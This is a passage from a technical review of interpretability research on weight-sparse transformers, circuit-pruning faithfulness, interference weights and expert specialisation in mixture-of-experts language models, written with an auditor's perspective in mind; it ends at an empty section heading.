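The main reason to train a language model with very few connections is to understand it, since scattered zero weights do almost nothing to make it run more efficiently on chips. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers of this kind on Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

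Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of connections, so Gao and colleagues limit it after each training step. They keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit is loose at first and tightens over roughly the first half of training. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. Gao and colleagues also tried a smoothed penalty on the number of nonzero weights, but those models' predictions were slightly worse.

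Setting almost all weights to zero imposes a wiring cost that depends only on the number of connections, not their length, because the neurons have no positions. In Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, a penalty on the number of connections was enough to produce modules. These transformers have a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Every matrix gets the same fraction of nonzero weights, even if the model would predict better with more connections in one layer and fewer in another.

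A quota could make a transformer easier to read by discouraging superposition. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from all the channels, or numbers, in the residual stream, through which the layers communicate. In a sparse one, a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, so spreading a concept over many of them would use up scarce connections. Gao and colleagues also limited activity directly, by setting all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero at most points in the network.

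### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should come next.

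For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the model that can do it. The building blocks are called nodes. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. The program gives every node a mask, which is an on-off switch, and trains the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimizes

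task loss + c × number of nodes switched on

where c sets how much each extra node counts against the circuit. A switch jumps from off to on, so it has no useful gradient, and the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.

The program switches a node off by holding it at its average activity over the training text, not at zero. The rest of the model still receives this average value, which carries no information about the current input. Gao and colleagues normally looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

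### How much smaller the circuits are

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit for a task, the model did that task badly, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the difference may come from how Gao and colleagues measured circuit size. They mainly counted edges, and a sparse model has few edges between any given set of nodes. The same thing happened in the pruned vision transformers that Zhang studied. Their circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the original model's at 70% sparsity and about 9 times fewer at 90%, but no fewer nodes. The weight counts fell only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Counting edges is unlikely to fully explain Gao and colleagues' result, though, because a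 replication that counted nodes also found smaller circuits in sparse language models on most of its tasks. Training a model with few connections from the start seems to organise it differently from deleting connections afterwards.

With the total size of the model fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller, and so easier to interpret, but made the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because there were then more possible positions for those connections. More training data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

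Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce the computation needed, but Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, which rules out using the method to train a frontier model.

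### Closing a string and counting brackets

The number of edges in a circuit is only a stand-in for whether a person can understand it, so Gao and colleagues also chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each.

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two neurons in an early MLP layer. The first is active for an opening quotation mark of either kind, so it marks where the string began. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the signal from the second to the end of the string. The number that arrives there is positive if the closing mark should be double and negative if it should be single.

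The circuit for closing lists is more complicated. In Python, square brackets enclose a list, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets where a flat one needs one. The model estimates the depth in three steps:

1. Some channels become active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages that activity over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel of the residual stream.
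3. Another attention head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model closes two brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket over 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and the full model, with nothing switched off, did so. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would make the model close two brackets, and it did.

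These predictions are some of the best evidence that any kind of wiring cost has helped people understand a network. The fourth check is whether an account predicts behaviour on new inputs, and long lists and misleading comments are unlike the examples that led to the account. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use the same method, although two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

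The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, is only partly understood. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. Gao and colleagues say they believe this is the algorithm, a weaker claim than they make about string closing.

### Circuits the full model does not use

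A small circuit can give the right answers without being the one the full model uses. Drori (2026) tested for this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer sparse models with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, trained on simple stories. Drori broadly reproduced the main result. The sparse models' circuits looked interpretable, and on two of three tasks they were smaller than a dense model's. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower.

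Drori then tested the pruning program on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model reads "when leo ran to the beach," and should continue with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense version, it should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this from stories, yet the program found a circuit that got it right more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task.

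This can happen because choosing which nodes to switch off is itself a kind of training. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the program can keep a combination whose effects happen to add up to the desired answer. The nonsense circuit is larger, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that real behaviour is easier to find than invented behaviour. But a circuit of 30 nodes would not look suspiciously large on its own.

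Even on sensible tasks, parts of the model did different things before and after pruning. One attention head attended mainly to the person's name in the full model but equally to all tokens in the pruned model. The pruned head still worked because the nodes it copied from hardly responded to anything except names. One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the pruned one. Another seemed to detect questions, but only after pruning. An analyst who labelled these nodes from the pruned model would have mislabelled them in the full model.

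The most worrying failure for an auditor occurs on inputs that were not used for pruning. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. In the pruning examples, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a model could get the pronoun right either by matching the sex of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first method also works when both people are of the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun 89% of the time with opposite sexes and 81% with the same sex, so it must mostly have been matching the first name.

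Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, changing only the random start and the order of the data, and 77 runs produced a circuit that met the target on the pruning examples. Many of those circuits relied on the shortcut, which the full model did not, and were wrong nearly every time when both people were of the same sex. The results also differed from run to run.

One cause may be layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Switching off most nodes shrinks the stream, so normalization enlarges what remains, and a few nodes that each contributed a little to the right answer can then produce it without the rest. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. These circuits generalized better to same-sex pairs in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so normalization cannot be the only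 problem. Zhang later limited the same effect in vision transformers and found that, without the limit, circuits in heavily pruned models looked misleadingly small.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori suggests that using averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had around 100 nodes. One commenter on the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, and reported that averages usually do.

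Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not pass a stricter test, in which replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on other text, not just its average, should not harm the task. This requirement was much harder to satisfy in early experiments.

The criticism weakens some of their results more than others. The factor of 16 depends entirely on the pruning program, and Drori proposes checking whether it holds with a more faithful one. The account of bracket counting is much safer because it correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. The criticism moderately weakens the finding that the task fails when a circuit is removed. That finding shows that the full model needs those nodes, but they could do something different there than in the pruned model.

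Another reply to Drori's post proposes a remedy in which, after the analyst has chosen which nodes to keep, another optimization program looks for the choice of remaining nodes to switch off that makes the result as bad as possible. If the kept nodes are enough to do the task, this choice should make little difference. If the circuit works only because certain other nodes are off, the program can turn those back on. The program also needs limits, such as having to make one choice for many inputs at once, or it can break even a good circuit by exploiting noise. *Interpreting LM Parameters* applies this idea to a dense language model with 67 million parameters, whose weights it splits into simpler components.

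### What a single weight is for

Starting from a task can also miss a node's other uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead start from single weights and examine when each one matters across ordinary text. They studied Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's experiments, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

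The researchers set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. They then give a language model the places where the predictions changed most, and it writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each as a short computer program that can be run on any text. For one weight in the Python model, the best description was that the current word is "import" or "from".

To test a description, they leave the weight off everywhere except where the description applies. The share of the lost accuracy that returns is called the recovery. They then do the reverse, turning the weight on only where the description does not apply, and call the share that returns the inverse. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse, so

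score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

The weight passes if the score is at least 0.75 and the description covers no more than half the text. A description that picked places at random could not score above about 0.5. For "import" or "from", recovery was 100% and the inverse was 0%.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
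| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one had about six times as many reliable weights. Descriptions work best for weights with a large effect, and the dense models had hardly any, which probably explains some of the gap. A dense model might still be interpretable in terms of groups of weights.

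The method can also correct a description that is too simple. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Its inputs show that it also actively excludes verbs of thinking, such as "believed", which would be hard to tell from the neuron's activations alone.

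Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their descriptions specify when a weight matters, not what it computes. The descriptions rarely involve tokens more than two or three positions away, and the language they are written in can't express conditions like "this refers to a person". The true share of understandable weights could therefore be higher. The measured share also depends on which language model writes the descriptions, by up to about 30 percentage points in the less strict test, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass reliably.

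### Connections that do nothing useful

A dense model's weights are also hard to read because some strong connections serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows how this happens in a one-layer transformer. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 channels, so the tokens cannot all have independent directions. When training strengthens the connection from one token to a likely successor, it also changes the connections to other tokens that share part of the same direction.

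For example, the strongest direct connection from the capitalised token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, but anyone reading the weights in order of size would start with it. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

To find them all, Turner and colleagues first had to list every direct connection. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the layer using a larger number of features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This expanded 2.9 million weights to about 331 million.

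They measured each virtual weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, meaning how much worse the predictions become on average without it. A weight's size did not reliably predict either. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the less effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the 30% left after the smaller cut is still about 99 million of the 331 million virtual weights, or 34 times as many weights as the original model had. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were at least slightly helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of them, about 8 million, would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, although removing many weights at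 once could have effects not captured by this estimate. They suspect that better features would give a sparser description, but that a better way of ranking the weights would not.

Training with sparse weights discourages interference weights because each connection uses up part of a fixed quota, which favors replacing useless connections with useful ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post from Gao's team, describes the method's big advantage as being a simple way to ensure there are no interference weights. The post also says this comes at "a terrible cost" because the models are so expensive to train.

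### From sparse models to dense ones

Nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way, so the value of sparse models depends largely on what researchers can learn from them about dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by taking a trained dense model and training a sparse one with the same number of layers, linked to it by "bridges". Between layers, one bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates it back.

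The training rewards accurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. This is meant to make the sparse model follow the dense one step by step instead of only reaching the same answers. Each hybrid crosses only once, so training does not test most possible mixtures of sparse and dense layers.

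Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing a single channel in the sparse model and using the bridges to translate that change into the dense model. In a four-layer sparse model, they found a channel that encoded the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string opened with a double mark, set the channel to the value it would have for a single mark, and translated the difference. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines that should end in a colon, such as "while True", from lines that should not, such as "return True". This also shifted the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

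These are two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model, so they show little more than that the idea can work. A channel that can steer the dense model also may not be the one the model normally uses, or may not match it exactly. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in larger dense models. They also suggest bridging a frontier model only on a narrow set of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take less computation than explaining everything the model does.

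Sparse wiring can also be added after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

This method inserts a new set of units between the inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs, given by the matrix A, and writes to a few outputs, given by the matrix B, so an experimenter can switch it off separately. The method doesn't require training a sparse model from scratch, and fitting A and B takes less than 1% of the data that competing methods need for an equally accurate replacement.

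On simple language tasks, the circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than those from the rival methods. Yan and colleagues tested this on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, though in that model they replaced only one matrix. In the smaller GPT-2, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, which required further training of the nonzero values. They chose each circuit by ranking units individually by estimated contribution, not by searching over combinations. Ranking this way leaves less room for the false circuits that Drori found, but the comparison still relies on holding every unit outside the circuit at its average.

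Sparse wiring may not always be necessary either. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and use those neurons to trace circuits. This fits Han and colleagues' finding of specialised neurons in large models that had no wiring cost.

### Whether small circuits are modules

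A small circuit need not be a module. Gao and colleagues need a task to find a circuit, but under the first of the four checks, a module should be visible in the wiring before anyone knows what it does. They did not divide each sparse model into groups or calculate Q. A high Q would mean little here anyway, because random networks with so few connections also have a high Q.

Gao and colleagues considered whether someone could find their circuits without the tasks. The main components of the string-closing circuit are two neurons and two attention channels. Only 41 edges connect these to the rest of the network, and 9 of those belong to the circuit, so they are optimistic that someone could trace it from the wiring alone. They think this would be difficult for the bracket counter, because its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified account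 leaves out have another 1,217.

Sparse weights help most with the third check, whether a part works through a small, known set of inputs and outputs. In a sparse transformer, a later layer can read a channel of the residual stream only if its weight for that channel is nonzero, so an analyst can list every component that might use what is written there. Distance penalties never achieved this in a transformer, and the small transformer in *Seeing is Believing* remained hard to interpret.

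The evidence on the second check is incomplete. Removing a circuit ruins its own task, but removing a module should also leave other tasks mostly unharmed, and Gao and colleagues did not report testing this. They describe the circuits for different tasks as disentangled because each one is compact, but compact circuits can still overlap. For example, twenty circuits of 12 nodes each could all have the same 10 nodes in common.

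Some overlap between the circuits is likely, because several of the 20 tasks depend on the same things, such as recognizing an opening bracket, and building a separate detector for each task would waste the model's few connections. Gao and colleagues say that concepts in their more complex circuits are often still spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. When they looked at ordinary code instead of the task examples, only some nodes in the string-closing circuit responded exclusively to what their labels described.

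The closest measurement of overlap between circuits comes from Zhang's vision transformers. In the dense model, 2.66% of nodes appeared in at least 90% of the circuits, about 14 times as many as for random circuits of the same size. Pruning did not reduce this sharing, but circuits in models trained with sparse weights from the start might share fewer nodes.

Sharing components between tasks is not necessarily bad for an auditor. A quotation-mark detector that serves five tasks still detects quotation marks. The danger is in changing or removing it without knowing about the other four tasks. To check the four components that close strings for other uses, an auditor would follow the 32 edges that the circuit does not use. In a dense model, the same check could mean following thousands of connections from every neuron.

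## What the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in

Training with sparse weights takes too much compute for frontier models, but many large models are already divided into parts called experts. The experts in these mixture-of-experts (MoE) models read from the residual stream and write back to it, with no direct connections between experts in the same layer. An auditor can therefore locate the experts without analysing the wiring, but researchers disagree about what the experts do.

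Developers of some models, including DeepSeek-V3, reported experts that specialise in broad subjects such as biology or code. Other researchers found that the choice of expert depends mainly on grammar or on the token itself. Mixtral has eight experts per layer, and its developers saw no obvious patterns by topic in which ones were chosen. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language scientists use for formulas. Lasy and colleagues argue that a typical expert handles a collection of unrelated things.

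A router could hardly choose experts by subject alone, because many tokens don't belong to any subject. Falke and colleagues built a router that sent tokens to experts reserved for their language. Small models predicted text best when this rule applied only to the half of the tokens that most clearly belonged to one language, and the router could place the rest freely. They did worst when the rule applied to every token, including digits and punctuation.

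### Can one neuron detect a concept?

Herbst and colleagues first asked whether the neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They compared six models of each kind on 58 concepts, such as adverbs, LaTeX superscripts and loops in program code. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it, and scored each neuron j by

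score for neuron j = | average activity with the concept − average activity without it |

They then trained a probe to recognise the concept from only the k highest-scoring neurons, with k between 1 and 64. If a single neuron is enough, the concept has something close to a neuron of its own. They rated each probe by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real examples it detects. A perfect probe scores 1 on both.

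With one neuron, the MoE models often came close to their best scores, while the dense models did much worse and needed more neurons to reach similar scores. OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses 1 billion for each token, beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total size. MoE models with sparser routing also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, although Mixtral still beat comparable dense models.

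The comparison favours MoE models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer of a dense model and from any expert of an MoE model. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts, and the best of a larger group tends to be better even if the typical member is not. OLMoE also has about three times as many neurons. The trend with routing sparsity could also reflect the number of experts, since Mixtral has 256 and Qwen3 has 6,144. These two models are closer in neuron count, at 3.7 and 4.7 million, so that alone probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

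The MoE probes also used only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert. This is reasonable, because an idle expert computes nothing, but it makes the tests small. An average Qwen3 expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving fewer than 80 for testing, compared with 1,250 in a dense model. Chance can inflate the best score among thousands of such small tests. The filter can also leave far more examples of a concept than non-examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples, a probe that labels every token as one has an F1 of 0.95, which is due to the router's selection of tokens. Results for typical experts, and for dense models tested on the same filtered tokens, would show how much of the MoE advantage comes from the neurons.

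### Less superposition in toy models

There is some theoretical reason to expect an advantage. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained tiny networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The dense network showed superposition, meaning that it stored more features than it had dimensions. Dividing the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts reduced superposition, and more experts reduced it further. A feature in an MoE network can interfere only with others in the same expert, rather than with any feature in the network. The dense network still reconstructed the features more accurately, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

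Herbst and colleagues cite this work as showing that sparser routing reduces superposition. But that comparison varied the number and size of the experts and hardly changed the fraction that were active, which was 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20. In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues kept one expert active and raised the total from one to two or three. This made routing sparser and reduced superposition, but it also made the network larger.

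They also use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition. A feature can meet that definition without having its own neuron, so their result doesn't imply that single-neuron probes will work. In 100 toy models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition, and 387 had exactly one. The router tended to match experts to such features. It chose an expert with exactly one about 10% of the time overall, but 67% of the time when that feature was the only one present.

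In principle, a mixture-of-experts model could remove all superposition by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. For 100 features occurring ten at a time, it would need about 17 trillion experts.

### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe each expert in a sentence. They measured an expert's effect on a token by multiplying the size of its output by the router's weight for it. They then gave a language model 20 snippets on which the expert had some of its largest effects, and the tokens its output made more likely, and asked it to write a label. To test the label, a language model used it to judge whether each of 20 other snippets came from that expert. Ten were more of the expert's strongest snippets, and ten came from other experts in the same layer. Most labels for experts in OLMoE, Qwen3 and a third model, ERNIE,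 had an F1 score above 0.8.

Some of the labels are very narrow. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes the jargon of role-playing games, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The labelling failures mostly came from generalising too quickly. One expert's label was about common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.", but the expert also completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle".

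The tokens an expert receives can be a poor guide to what it does. The role-playing expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", but raises the probability of terms such as "raid" and "spell". Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into groups and scored how far the tokens each expert received and promoted differed from its layer's average, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. With 5,000 groups, the bracket-closing expert scored 0.07 for the tokens it received and 0.35 for the tokens it promoted. Counting only the tokens routed to it would have missed its speciality. *Beyond Routing* (2026), a study of experts in an image model, likewise reports that routing alone mischaracterises what they encode.

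In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because merging groups can hide a difference between two distributions but can't create one, so finer sorting will almost always give a higher score.

Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the labels predict what experts do on new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, a language model wrote 20 test sentences from the label alone. One for the role-playing expert was "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", which should continue with "mana". They then calculated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the score of the expected word. In most cases the labelled expert ranked in the top eight. On sentences meant for other experts, 80% of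 the time the router didn't pick that expert at all.

OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert is almost certain to rank in the top eight once the router has picked it. A randomly chosen expert would not be used 87.5% of the time, so the 80% is no better than chance. The matching sentences are more informative, because the router consistently picked the labelled expert, which would happen only one time in eight by chance. This is some evidence on the fourth check, that an account predicts behaviour on new inputs. But Herbst and colleagues calculated contributions without removing any experts, so the check on removal remains open.

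### What makes the router choose an expert

Lasy and colleagues gave the same labelling method a harder test, and it did much worse. Herbst and colleagues had used equal numbers of passages in which the router did and did not pick the expert, so always predicting that it did would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 passages in which the router picked the expert and 85 in which it did not, which lowers that score to 0.26. The 15 were also ordinary passages, not those with the largest effects. On this test the labels scored 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.31 in OLMoE, where 19% of the labels scored zero.

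The two sets of results are consistent if the labels describe what an expert does when it is most influential, rather than what it does most of the time. Herbst and colleagues drew each expert's snippets from the top 40 out of roughly 62,500. An expert that seems to specialise in role-playing games on those 40 may mostly process something else.

To find out what else, Lasy and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream. For every expert they estimated how much each feature helps it to be among the router's top choices, and kept the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens it received. A language model described the features, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covers one subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features are a random assortment, the expected number of clusters is

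50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One gpt-oss expert responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another responds to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons.

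An average of about 11 is a third of the way from chance to a single subject, so the experts have some coherence. The method may also make them look more mixed than they are. Each feature could belong to only one expert, so if three experts share a subject, its best features may all be assigned to one of them, leaving the others with a miscellaneous set. A broad subject such as code could also span several of the 50 clusters. The chance figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it, bringing it closer to the observed average. The result is strong evidence against one narrow subject per expert, but weaker evidence that an expert's features are unrelated.

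Lasy and colleagues explain the mixture of unrelated features in each expert partly by interference between features that share neurons. An expert can store injuries and diodes in the same neurons with little confusion because they rarely come up together, whereas injuries and bleeding often do and would interfere more. A router that separates related features and combines unrelated ones therefore lets each expert store more. Load balancing over few documents may also encourage this mixing.

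This argument is plausible, and it fits the toy models, where features compete only within their own expert. But Lasy and colleagues did not train models to test it. On the other hand, related features may need similar processing, which one expert could provide for all of them. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by meaning or by the processing they need.

Their own explanations, written from each expert's 45 most predictive features, scored 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens most often routed to the expert. In OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Even with the better explanations, predictions that an expert would run in gpt-oss-20b were right only about 47% of the time. Most of the missing information is in the features but gets lost in the description. In one layer, a classifier that used the features directly predicted routing with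 an F1 of 0.73. Limiting it to one active feature per token reduced this to 0.19, so the router responds to many features at once, and a short label can't capture them all.

### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing without referring to subjects or tasks. Because the router's scores are just a token's list of numbers, h, multiplied by a matrix P, for two tokens

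difference in scores = P × (h₁ − h₂)

If two tokens are represented by similar lists of numbers, the router must give the experts similar scores for both, and will usually pick the same ones. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in five models. Two very different tokens can also end up with the same experts, because the router discards most of the information in each list. In DeepSeek-V3, it turns about 7,000 numbers into 256 scores.

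The argument shows that the router adds little of its own, so any specialisation in the routing has to come from the way the rest of the model arranges tokens in the residual stream. Despite the title, that doesn't make specialisation a myth. A classifier that detects dogs by multiplying by a matrix also follows geometry, and it still detects dogs. Wang and colleagues found that mathematical texts and general web pages have different arrangements and use different experts, which supports specialisation by subject at a coarse level.

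The same account helps explain why some researchers found that routers choose experts by token and others found that they choose by topic. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into everyday text and into code. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router picked largely the same experts both times, because the residual stream there still mostly reflects the token. In later layers, the stream contained more information from the surrounding text, and the router's choices diverged.

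At a finer level, the routing was hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems, and recorded which experts three MoE models used on them. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one language model. So the choice of experts depended about as much on which language model wrote the solution as on the problem. This isn't evidence against experts that specialise in mathematics as a whole, because every text was mathematical.

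The more serious finding for an auditor is that a prompt may not reveal which experts the answer will use. One model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in a related pair. Once it began to answer, the experts it used stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from the prompts which would happen. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon until it began to write.

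That extreme case may be specific to gpt-oss-20b. Its answers start with the same fixed tokens whatever the prompt, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the last layers are already preparing them. The similarity weakened when they removed the standard formatting around the prompt, and ERNIE, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace before answering, showed nothing comparable. Still, researchers usually label experts using text that the model only reads, so the labels may not describe what the experts do when the model writes.

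### From routing to outputs

Two studies from November 2026 looked at what experts produce and found more order than the routing suggests. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about a million features on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. An active feature's activation is a weighted sum of the layer's output values plus a constant, so everything but the constant splits exactly into contributions from the eight experts in use.

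These contributions were more concentrated than the router's weights. In layer 30, the largest weight averaged 23%, but the leading expert supplied an average of 51% of a feature's positive contributions. Across the three layers, 85 to 93% of features had only one or two main experts (those supplying at least a fifth of the total). Most pairs of experts shared almost no features. Judging by descriptions of these features, one expert handles Java and Android programming, another handles the visible part of websites, and others handle different parts of mathematics. Features with two main experts usually belonged to closely related specialities.

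These findings seem to contradict the evidence that experts handle unrelated features, but this may partly reflect how Zhuo and colleagues summarised the data. An average expert in layer 30 was a main expert for about 9,000 features. They described up to 2,000 of these per expert and looked for themes in the most frequent words, which would reveal a dominant theme but could easily miss a few hundred unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues counted clusters among only 20 features, so unrelated ones were easier to notice. Another possible reason is that Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE, so each may be more specialised.

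An untrained control would help because an autoencoder might tie most features to one or two experts even if the division of labour were arbitrary. Each expert has its own output weights, which may favour certain directions in the residual stream. This could explain the small overlap between experts, but not why features about Java end up together.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that experts are the wrong unit of analysis. They studied six MoE models on text from five areas: chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each area they ranked neurons by the total size of their contributions, including the router's weight, and took the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same area shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, and two from different areas shared 15 to 24%. Neurons chosen at random would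 overlap by about 6%.

The neurons that ranked among the top for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. For a given kind of text, about 13 to 23% of the experts in a layer had more than their share of these neurons, and together they held 66 to 83% of them. The router also sent those experts more of that text. But the same experts also contained neurons for other kinds of text and received other text. A count of routed tokens can therefore show that an expert receives more code even though no expert handles only code. Zhou and colleagues switched off the top neurons for a kind of text and report that the models rely on them.

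Between successive checkpoints in OLMoE's pre-training, the ranking of experts by importance barely changed, but the ranking of individual neurons kept shifting. By the end, the neuron ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with the one at the first checkpoint. Later training, which turns the model into an assistant, changed the neuron ranking much less. An auditor could therefore reuse much of an analysis of a finished base model, but not one from early in pre-training.

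### What an auditor could conclude

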